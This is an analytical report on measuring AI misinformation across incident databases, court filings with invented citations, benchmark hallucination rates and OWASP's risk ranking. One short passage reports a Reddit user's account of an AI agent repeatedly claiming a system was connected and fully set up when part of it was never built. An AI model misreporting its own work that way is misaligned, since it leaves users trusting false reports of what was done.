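MIT reports that about half of all incidents in the tracker are labelled intentional, and that the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake video. It also reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of recorded incidents. The two groups probably overlap heavily. Including or excluding deliberate falsehoods, or pictures and sound, can therefore change the count of misinformation incidents far more than a few coding errors would.

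The 988 labelled incidents on AIID's page give some idea of the range:

| Subdomains counted as misinformation | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 only | 105 | 11% |
| 3.1 and 4.1 | 189 | 19% |
| 3.1, 4.1 and 4.3 | 382 | 39% |

None of these figures is the true share of misinformation, because all three leave out false answers that coders filed under overreliance or lack of capability. The larger ones also include events that did not depend on a false statement, such as surveillance.

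The subdomains also mix media. A phishing email written by a chatbot and a phone call in a cloned voice both belong in 4.3, but only the email is clearly output from a language model. To tell them apart, an analyst also needs the tracker's field for the system's purpose.

Measuring how often misinformation occurs requires specifying both the intent and the medium, and the right choice depends on who needs the figure. A hospital considering a chatbot for patients needs to know about unintentional errors in text. An election authority is more concerned with deliberate deception, in fake recordings as much as in fake articles. OWASP's definition is limited to language models but doesn't specify intent, so it covers the hospital's problem but only part of the election authority's.

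Mengesha and colleagues settle such choices by writing a precise question before counting records. Their software then separates records that match the whole question from those that match only part of it. For example, the question "Among briefs filed in American courts this year, how many cite a case that a language model invented?" specifies the medium and leaves little doubt about intent, since few lawyers would knowingly cite an invented case when the other side can look it up.

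## Invented citations in court filings: what a specialised count shows

Most false answers leave no public trace, but a false citation in a court filing often does. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look it up, since discrediting it helps their client, and the judge or a clerk may too. A citation usually gives a volume and page number, so the check tends to have a clear result. If the case does not exist, the judge may say so in a public ruling.

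A party that fails to check its opponent's citations can lose money. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined one side about $10,000 in 2025 for a brief with invented citations. According to *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), a guide from the legal software company Clio, the court refused to award the other side its legal fees for the extra work because that side should have caught the errors itself.

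The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

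In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they had defended the citations instead of correcting them. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

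By 25 May 2025 there were 116 known cases of invented citations in court filings, from 12 countries, including 20 from that month. Willison (2025), a software developer, recalls suspecting in 2023 that publicity about the mistake would keep other lawyers from repeating it.

### The Charlotin database

Those 116 cases came from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had started the month before because he could find little data on the problem. It lists decisions from any country in which a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed.

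Charlotin relies on tips, targeted searches and software, and sometimes on his own judgement. In one entry from January 2026, the court had not established whether a brief contained any hallucinations. He included it with a note that his own citation checker had found at least two.

The database has grown quickly. The table combines Willison's count with later counts from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

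| Date of count | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

Over the whole period, Charlotin found and added about four decisions a day, including some that courts had issued long before. Robert reports 462, 435 and 376 decisions from the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 from the fourth quarter by late November. Those add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But the database held only 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, so about 230 of the decisions added later were from before 2026.

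The same delay makes the counts for recent quarters too low. If the database still lacks one in four decisions from the third quarter of 2026, as it did for older decisions at the end of 2025, the true count is about 500 and there may have been no decline since the start of the year. The drop in the fourth quarter is steeper, from about four decisions a day to two, but the data for the most recent weeks are also the least complete.

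Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but judges may also have stopped writing about invented citations because they are no longer surprised by them. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases.

The AI Incident Database, a general collection, lists 105 incidents of false or misleading information of every kind. One researcher who looked only at courts found more than 20 times as many decisions involving invented citations.

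### Who files invented citations

People without lawyers account for most of the recorded cases. Of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 (59%) from people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports that self-represented people had filed the invented cases in 78% of 111 Canadian decisions.

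The pattern is similar in the United Kingdom. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's collection of confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, reached 100 entries in October. Lee provisionally places 64% of them in a category made up mostly of people without lawyers and 18% in one for lawyers and their staff. The rest are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24 of the entries.

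Lee warns that these percentages don't show which group makes errors more often, because that depends on how many filings each group makes. The best figures on this are American. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented people took part in 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding cases brought by prisoners. They account for a far higher share of American entries, 59%. Some of the difference arises because the entries include state courts, where more people go without a lawyer. But self-represented people are also the least likely to know that a chatbot can invent a case or to subscribe to a legal database.

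The most detailed study of lawyers is by Pfefferkorn (2025), a Stanford researcher. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to early October 2025, which involved 129 firms and government offices. Half of these were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

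Pfefferkorn notes that small practices dominate the American profession, so they would account for most of the errors even if every lawyer were equally likely to make one. Their share of the errors therefore doesn't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known firms, has since apologised for invented citations.

Pfefferkorn found no American prosecutors in the data, but some have appeared since, including one in California that Charlotin lists for January 2026. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court in London. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

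### Errors and penalties

An entirely invented case is the most conspicuous error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, drew up a longer list from American filings:

- the case does not exist
- the name belongs to one case and the reference to another
- the case is real, but the page number is wrong
- the quotation does not appear in the case
- the case does not support the argument

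To test how well AI catches these errors, Liu and colleagues planted them in passages from briefs written before ChatGPT and added some false case summaries that models had written. GPT-5, with access to a legal database and the web, found 84% of the errors in the test passages but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's coding tool, was right 76% of the time when it flagged something but found only 63% of the errors.

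People checking a brief by hand face a similar difficulty, because they have to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. If improved models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the number of recorded decisions could fall faster than the number of misleading briefs.

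Many entries end without a penalty. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, from two orders in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Payments include fines and the other side's legal fees. Macintosh Zheng (2026) found in *Inconsistent consequences* that Canadian courts and tribunals imposed no consequence in 60 of 177 decisions. One Canadian lawyer had to pay C$17,550 in costs, while another order was for C$100.

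The size of a penalty is a poor guide to how much harm the false citation did, because courts also punish what lawyers do afterwards. The Fifth Circuit ordered one lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, with all but 90 days on probation. Much of the burden also falls on people who never used the AI but have to spend time proving that a cited source does not exist, as happened with the false vulnerability reports to curl.

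### Do legal research tools solve the problem?

Several companies sell AI tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering, which should make invented cases less likely. Varun Magesh and colleagues published the best-known test of these tools in a legal journal in 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the test found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. According to Pfefferkorn, it compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI with OpenAI's GPT-4.

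Magesh and colleagues ran those tests in 2024, so the figures describe products more than two years old. The researchers also counted answers that misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support the answer, so the result doesn't mean that up to a third of the citations were invented.

Liu and colleagues later tested ordinary chatbots instead. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT, each the free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% wrong, because either the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions also gave more citations per document, often to obscure cases that take longer to verify.

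At GPT-5.1's rate, about three in four briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one false citation, assuming the errors were independent. The experiment does not cover the much stronger models OpenAI has since released. Liu and colleagues also concluded that the number of affected filings was growing steadily, but they plotted a cumulative total, which cannot fall.

Errors from specialised tools still reach courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. In Vaquill's count, 117 of the American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't show which product is safer without data on how often lawyers use each one.

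### State v. Smith and the question of origin

In the other 470 American entries involving lawyers, the tool is almost always listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Often the judge inferred the use of AI from the error itself, and that inference can be wrong.

The origin of an invented citation can be uncertain. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal had cited two cases that did not exist. She admitted that they did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but she could not explain how the citations got there. She told the court she had not used generative AI to write that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments based on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations came from, because lawyers must verify their sources whether or not they use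 AI.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. The entry accurately described the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. The available evidence does not show where the citations came from. Her denial does not prove that AI played no part, since a colleague could have used it or she could have copied the citations from something a model wrote.

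People also make such errors without AI. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a Puerto Rico case from 2009, and their software found more than ten citation mistakes in briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. Canadian Lawyer's *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* reports 38 cases in which Canadian judges, in their own decisions, paired a case name with the wrong reference number. Slips like these are likely to explain a wrong number but much less likely to explain a detailed precedent that never existed.

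In Canada, Macintosh Zheng counted 82 decisions in which the court found or presumed that AI had invented the cited cases, and separately counted 29 in which the court did not establish their source. If none of the 29 involved AI, including them would overstate the number of AI-related decisions by about a third.

### Estimating a rate

Turning the count into a rate requires the number of cases in which a false citation could have appeared. Clio divides about 955 American entries by roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million includes cases from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people used AI for legal work, and many lawsuits end before anyone files a brief with citations. Clio, which sells AI tools to lawyers, acknowledges that the rate would be much higher among filings written with AI.

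A narrower estimate is possible for federal civil cases in 2026:

1. Charlotin's database contains 1,273 decisions from the first nine months of the year. If 68% were American, as in the whole database in October, that is about 870.
2. Of the 44 American entries dated 9 to 23 January 2026, 32 came from federal courts. The same fraction of 870 gives about 630 decisions in nine months, or 840 in a year.
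3. Shah and Levy's figures imply about 247,000 federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year. The estimate assumes the same number for 2026.
4. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a sample of federal complaints and found AI-written text in 18% of those from early 2026. If that holds for all the cases, about 44,000 involved AI.

Dividing 840 by 247,000 gives 3.4 recorded cases per 1,000, about 140 times Clio's figure. Among cases involving AI, the recorded rate is 19 per 1,000. The true rates depend on how many affected cases end up in the database, which nobody has measured:

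| Share of affected cases that reach the database | Affected cases per year | Per 1,000 federal civil cases | Per 1,000 cases involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 840 | 3.4 | 19 |
| 90% | 930 | 3.8 | 21 |
| 10% | 8,400 | 34 | 190 |

Errors in attribution affect the estimate much less than the detection rate does. If AI had nothing to do with a quarter of the recorded decisions, the count would fall from 840 to 630, whereas lowering the assumed detection rate from 90% to 10% multiplies the estimate by nine.

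Some of the other assumptions make the estimate too high. The 840 decisions include appeals, criminal cases and prisoners' cases, which are not in the 247,000 figure, and one lawsuit can produce several decisions. Decisions that Charlotin has not yet found make the estimate too low.

The figure for AI use is especially uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a detector that flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the county's complaints from 2026, using a method calibrated on filings from Charlotin's database. If a third of federal cases involved AI, the recorded rate among them would be about 10 per 1,000 instead of 19.

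Either rate is far below what GPT-5.1's error rate would produce if people routinely filed long, unchecked briefs. Many people may check the citations or use better tools, and many complaints cite few cases or none. Most false citations may also go unnoticed. Checking every citation in a random sample of briefs would help settle which explanation is right.

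## How often misinformation appears in general incident collections

In general collections of AI incidents, misinformation accounts for roughly one record in ten if the term covers only unintended falsehoods. If the term also covers deliberate disinformation, misinformation is one of the largest groups. Most of the disagreement between collections comes from this choice of definition, though they also differ in which AI systems they cover, where their records come from and who labels them.

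In January 2025, the AI Incident Database (AIID) contained 869 incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort them into MIT's seven risk domains. GPT-4o classified each incident three times, and a label counted if it came up at least twice. Misinformation accounted for 13% of incidents, behind discrimination and toxic content (27%), system failures (24%) and malicious use (22%). Most of the malicious use was fraud and targeted manipulation, which made up 15% of all incidents.

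The 13% figure may be slightly too high. When Rao and colleagues tested their method on the 967 written risks in MIT's repository, GPT-4o's labels matched those of MIT's coders 83% of the time, but it labelled as misinformation 26 risks that the coders had put in other domains. AIID's page of MIT labels covers more incidents (988) but has slightly fewer in the misinformation domain (109, against about 113 in Rao and colleagues' count). Since both counts use the same seven domains, the difference probably comes from how each labeller applied them.

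MIT's AI Incident Tracker covers about 1,600 AIID incidents. MIT reports that malicious actors are the largest domain and system failures the second largest, so misinformation can rank no higher than third. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents drawn from news reports, uses MIT's subdomains and classifies 11% of its incidents as false or misleading information (subdomain 3.1), compared with 20% as lack of capability, 18% as cyberattacks and weapons, and 12% as fraud.

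*Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,126 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or sound) from news outlets, incident databases, regulators and academic papers. "Disinformation and Hallucinations" is one of the three largest of its 28 risk types, along with impersonation and fraud, and harm to reputation and dignity.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection by merging AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor (AIM) for *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of companies' securities filings. Removing duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Malicious use accounts for 43% of these and system failures for 13%. The study gives more detail on 1,901 incidents involving companies with American securities filings. Of these, 65 belong to subdomain 3.2, harm to the shared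 information environment, and roughly 170 to 3.1.

| Collection | Date | Incidents | What counts as misinformation | Share or rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, sorted by Rao and colleagues | January 2025 | 869 | MIT domain 3 | 13%, fourth of seven domains |
| MIT tracker | 2026 | About 1,600 | MIT domain 3 | Third at best of seven domains |
| *RiskNet* | June 2026 | – | MIT subdomain 3.1 | 11%, fourth among subdomains |
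| He and colleagues | 2026 | 1,126, generative AI only | Hallucinations and deliberate disinformation together | Among the three largest of 28 risk types |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | September 2026 | 9,001, with detail on 1,901 | MIT subdomains 3.1 and 3.2 | Of the 1,901: about 9% in 3.1 and 3% in 3.2 |

### Why the collections disagree

Misinformation probably ranks high in He and colleagues' collection for two reasons. Their category includes deliberate fake news, which MIT would file under malicious use. They also leave out incidents involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and other systems that do not generate content, which raises the share of every kind of false content even if the number of false statements stays the same.

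He and colleagues also derived 12 value categories from the same incidents, which separate factual hallucinations from disinformation and fraud. Their examples suggest that this distinction is hard to make. Food delivery merchants who used AI to make fake pictures of their dining rooms appear under factual hallucinations, although they presumably meant to mislead customers. The man who ate sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT appears under physical harm.

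Allmendinger and colleagues wrote explicit rules for such cases. They define 3.1 as false content that misled someone without anyone intending to deceive, but they make an exception for fake political media. A political fake belongs to 4.1, the subdomain for disinformation, if a campaign, a state or another known group made or spread it, and to 3.1 if it is a single fake and nobody knows who was behind it. A fake video of a candidate could therefore count as misinformation at first and as malicious use after a journalist traces it to a rival's campaign.

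These rules are at least easy to apply consistently. Claude Opus 5.5, which did the coding, reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. MIT's two reviewers agreed with each other much less on severity. However, consistent labels can still put accidents and deception in the same category.

Malicious use makes up nearly twice as large a share of the merged collection as it did of AIID in January 2025. One reason may be that AIM, which supplied 68% of the merged incidents, uses software to scan the world's news, whereas people choose what to submit to AIID. The merged collection also covers another 20 months, during which deepfake scams became more common in the news.

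The 9% for subdomain 3.1 probably overstates its share of the full 9,001 incidents. Malicious use makes up only 8% of the 1,901 incidents with securities filings, partly because many scam reports do not identify the company whose AI was involved. If 3.1 makes up the same share of non-malicious incidents in both groups, about 500 of the 9,001 incidents (6%) belong to it. This estimate is rough because large American companies also have a different mix of accidents from everyone else.

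Misinformation ranks second in Lambros and Wilson's analysis, but this also depends on a broad definition, because their records include many AIAAIC entries about deepfakes and deliberate falsehoods.

### Misinformation reports fell in 2025 while fraud rose

In a January 2026 article in *TIME*, Booth used MIT's labels and found that reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Reports of malicious actors, especially scammers and people spreading disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. AIID as a whole grew much more slowly, by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

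The same shift appears in the MIT AI Risk Repository, where fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a larger proportion of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion due to lack of capability fell. The proportion of incidents that people caused intentionally also rose every year.

A growing number of scams lowers misinformation's share of incidents even if the number of misinformation incidents stays the same. Adding 400 scams to the 988 incidents on AIID's page would reduce the misinformation domain from 11% to 8% of the total. But Booth describes a fall in the number of reports, which an increase in scams doesn't explain.

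A drop in false answers is the least likely explanation. More people used chatbots in 2025 than in 2024, and evidence from outside the incident databases suggests that false answers increased. Charlotin's database of invented citations grew about sixfold between May and December 2025, although some of the additions were older decisions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in an audit that chatbots repeated false claims about the news almost twice as often in August 2025 as a year before.

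The way incidents are classified probably explains part of the fall. MIT's software assigns each incident to only one domain, so as more of the false content in the news comes from scammers and propagandists, more of it is classified as malicious use instead of misinformation. The misinformation category could therefore shrink even if a collection contained more falsehoods than ever. A change in the rules between 2024 and 2025 does not explain the fall, because the software labels all years in the same way.

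Journalists may also have lost interest in invented citations. In 2023, two New York lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT made news around the world. By late 2025, courts were issuing several decisions a day about such errors, and most were probably too routine for a newspaper to report. AIID depends on news articles, so an error that is no longer surprising can stop appearing in its records even as it becomes more common. This would help explain why Charlotin's database contains so many more cases than AIID.

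Incomplete data may have made the fall look larger than it was. Booth's figures for total incidents ran only to October 2025, and databases keep adding older events. Even if a type of incident occurred at a steady rate, comparing ten months with twelve would show a fall of one-sixth.

Two checks could separate these explanations. Researchers could take each year's court decisions from Charlotin's database and measure what fraction AIID recorded. If that fraction fell sharply, the press or AIID's contributors had lost interest. Researchers could also mix incidents from 2023 and 2025, remove the dates, and ask coders to mark every incident that involved a false statement, whatever its main category. If the number of marked incidents rose between those years, the decline came from giving each incident only one label. Until someone runs these checks, waning news interest and the one-label rule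 are better explanations than a real drop in false answers, but nobody can say how much each contributes.

### What news-based records miss

People often complain online about wrong answers from chatbots, even when no journalist would write about them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used these complaints to build a taxonomy of AI harms. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified 575,000 about harm from AI. It then extracted short descriptions of the problem from each post, merged similar ones and arranged them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without starting from MIT's scheme or any other.

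Hallucinations and inaccuracies were the second most common category, with 16% of the posts (about 92,000), behind general user frustration at 45%. A post could belong to several categories, so many of the frustrated users were probably also complaining about false answers.

Most of the errors in these posts are of a kind that incident databases leave out. The subcategories include arithmetic mistakes, faulty code, failure to follow instructions and made-up facts. Users described losing work time, getting incorrect tax advice and no longer knowing what to believe. Deepfakes and political propaganda, which make up much of the false content in the news, have their own category.

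Some incidents filed under other categories are also misinformation. One user wrote that an AI agent had repeatedly described a system as connected, working and fully set up, when part of it had never been built. Rowe and colleagues classify such cases as errors by autonomous agents. They also meet OWASP's definition of misinformation, because the agents make false statements that their users believe.

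The 92,000 figure counts posts, not incidents. Several people may complain about the same fault, and many complaints describe an annoyance rather than a loss. The filter also let in irrelevant posts. In a check of 100 posts, about 70% of those it had selected were about harm from AI. Removing 30% of the 92,000 would still leave more than 60,000 posts, compared with 105 incidents in AIID's subdomain 3.1.

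The Reddit data is also biased, because Reddit users are younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the general public, and because Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 forums where complaints about AI were most common. But another study of user reports, *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), supports the broad finding. It compared complaints about several language models and found that validity and reliability were the main concern for all of them.

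Misinformation appears much less often in a collection limited to children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or could have done so, 86% of them from AIM. They labelled each incident with one main harm to an individual, one wider harm to society and one main cause. Misinformation was the individual harm in 6 incidents and the wider harm in 24, less than 2% of the total in each case. The sexualisation of children was the individual harm in 316.

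Jiao and colleagues warn that how common a harm is in their collection does not show how often it happens to children who use AI, because the press favours sudden, shocking events and those that lead to legal action. The collection therefore cannot show that chatbots seldom mislead children. The police and the press may both become involved if a pupil uses AI to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, but newspapers are unlikely to report that a tutoring chatbot taught thousands of pupils the wrong rule for dividing fractions, even if some of them fail a test as a result.

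The misinformation category also leaves out some false answers. Hallucination was the main cause of 47 incidents, but in at least 41 of them the individual harm was not misinformation or the reports were too vague to classify it. For example, a false answer that frightens a child could count as psychological harm. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional because their two coders agreed only moderately on the causes.

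Together, these two sources show that the share of misinformation depends heavily on who reports the events. People who use chatbots at work complain about errors, while journalists who write about children and AI concentrate on abuse. Neither source gives a better estimate of the true share than AIID does.

### Tested error rates

Tests of chatbots can find errors that users miss, because the testers choose the questions and check every answer. NewsGuard's audit tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news or correct them. The chatbots gave false information in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. According to OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year*, they often treated unreliable sources as credible.

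These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the questions concern claims that are already misleading people, and few users ask mostly about those. The results are also more than a year old, and developers have since released much stronger models. But the results show that errors can become more frequent in a year when a database records less misinformation.

One record can cover many errors, as AIM's entry for the same audit shows. The entry combines 19 articles in Spanish, Italian and Arabic about NewsGuard's results. AIM's software labelled 18 of the articles as reports of an incident and one as a report of a hazard, so all the false answers from all the chatbots in the audit became one AI incident. That incident counts the same as a case in which one customer received the wrong refund policy.

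Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes more recent figures on the narrower question of how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test lets a model decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

Rates differ widely among the leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (also at maximum effort), 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

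A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false, because the calculation leaves out every question the model got right. Two invented models show the difference:

| Result on 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 15 |
| "I don't know" | 15 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 18% | 27% |

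Model A guesses twice as often as Model B when it can't answer correctly, but both give 15 wrong answers. Model A is also more likely to be right when it answers. The hallucination rate is a good measure of whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly. To estimate how much misinformation the model produces, we also need to know how often it faces such questions, which depends on what people ask.

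### From millions of errors to a few hundred records

Even a low error rate produces a huge number of false answers when many people use a model, and incident databases record only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 million factual questions in a year. It does not know the answer to 10% of them, and it guesses wrongly on half of those. The other fractions below are also invented, because nobody has measured them:

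| Step | Fraction that remains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a false answer | 1 in 20 | 5,000,000 |
| Someone acts on it | 1 in 10 | 500,000 |
| The person suffers a noticeable harm | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |
| The person traces the harm to the chatbot | 1 in 2 | 2,500 |
| The case becomes public | 1 in 5 | 500 |
| A database records it | 1 in 2 | 250 |

Only one false answer in 20,000 becomes a record. Most of the others do no harm, so 250 records are not an absurd summary of the year. But the database omits 4,750 people who suffered a noticeable harm, 19 for every one it includes.

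If the developer then releases a new model that guesses on 5% of the questions it cannot answer instead of 50%, the number of false answers falls to 500,000 and the number of records to 25. This improvement is smaller than the difference between the highest and lowest rates in Artificial Analysis's figures. If the chatbot also becomes ten times as popular, the database again receives 250 records, even though each answer is a tenth as likely to be false. If journalists then cover half as many of these cases, the number of records drops to 125, and the chatbot seems to have improved in a year when it did not change.

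## The OWASP comparison of expert votes with incident records

General incident collections cover AI harms of every kind, including car crashes and cloned voices. Lambros and Wilson looked only at the security of software built on language models, and asked whether OWASP's expert votes matched the public record on which risks matter most. The two rankings differed more on misinformation than on any other risk. Misinformation ranked second in the incident records, but largely because of a group of 342 records, about 5% of the total, and Lambros and Wilson didn't measure how often the labels in that group were right.

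The paper describes the comparison as exploratory. The work was done while OWASP was preparing its 2026 list and is not part of the official release.

### Where the records came from

Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records by searching three databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GHSA and OSV) for AI-related keywords and adding entries from AIAAIC. According to Wilson, in an article by the software security company ReversingLabs, 6,639 of these had enough detail to sort. Of those, 6,297 came from the vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC.

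Invicti describes the collection as "7,714 real LLM-related incidents", but most of the records are not incidents in the OECD's sense, because vulnerability databases list weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. The records therefore show the flaws people have found in AI software, which overlap only partly with what has harmed people.

This mixture matters especially for misinformation because AIAAIC is the only one of the four sources designed to record harm from a chatbot's false answer. Lambros and Wilson accept that the evidence for misinformation's high rank comes from the AIAAIC records.

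A different choice of sources could easily have changed the ranking, even if language models were just as truthful. Including the court decisions in Charlotin's database, as it stood in June 2026, would have added more than four times as many records as AIAAIC supplied, nearly all about misinformation. Leaving out AIAAIC would have removed most of the relevant evidence and probably lowered misinformation's rank.

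### One reviewer and 1,200 records

One of the two authors checked the language models' labels on 1,200 records. This reviewer chose a label from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes, then made a final decision. This order is a sensible safeguard, because a reader who sees a confident answer first tends to agree with it.

The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time. The final label differed in 553 cases, or 46%. If the 75% covers all 1,200 records, the reviewer first disagreed with the consensus on 900, so at least 347 labels changed to match it after the reviewer saw the models' votes. Many of those changes may have been improvements, since a model's label can reflect a detail that a tired reader misses. But Lambros and Wilson use the final labels as the correct answers when they test classifiers, and those answers are not independent of the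 language models' votes.

Lambros and Wilson say the study's central limitation is their reliance on a single reviewer. So far, the author who produced the ranking has also reviewed its labelling rules and statistics.

### How many experts voted

The expert ranking comes from a survey with about 29 respondents, although press accounts make the vote sound much larger. ReversingLabs describes hundreds of practitioners "weighing in on what matters most", and Invicti refers to the judgement of hundreds of practitioners who attack and defend these systems daily.

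The two figures probably count different people. OWASP (2026) describes the list as the work of hundreds of AI security experts, which could include people who wrote or commented on entries without answering the survey. OWASP's press release also mentions hundreds of contributing experts, but neither document gives the number of voters. Readers could easily confuse the two groups, and OWASP may have encouraged this, because ReversingLabs attributes its description to the official document.

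With 29 respondents, a few different answers could change the result. If 10 of them put misinformation among their top ten risks, that would be 34%, but the share among all similar practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 53%. With 300 respondents and the same 34%, the range would be about 29% to 40%. Both ranges assume that the people who answered were typical of those who did not. The survey still determines the entire score for three risks in the final ranking and three quarters of the score for the other risks.

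### Correcting the counts for labelling errors

The number of records that a classifier files under a category can be wrong in two ways. Some of those records don't belong there, and the classifier has put others that do belong somewhere else. Lambros and Wilson correct for both errors using precision, the fraction of records filed under a category that belong in it, and recall, the fraction of records belonging in it that the classifier found:

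true number = labelled number × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying by precision removes the records that don't belong. Dividing by recall adds an estimate of the ones the classifier missed.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 records as misinformation with a precision of 0.5, so 50 of the labels are correct. If recall is also 0.5, those 50 records are half of the true total, which is 100. The raw count is then right, but only because the two kinds of error cancel out. If recall is 0.01, the same 50 records are a hundredth of the total, and the estimate rises to 5,000.

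The full model treats all these quantities as uncertain. It uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more widely than they would if events occurred at random. The model produces 16,000 plausible sets of true numbers. Lambros and Wilson rank the categories in each set, then report each category's median rank and a 90% credible interval, the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks. They call the estimated numbers incidence rates, but these are not rates per use, because the model doesn't include how often people use language models.

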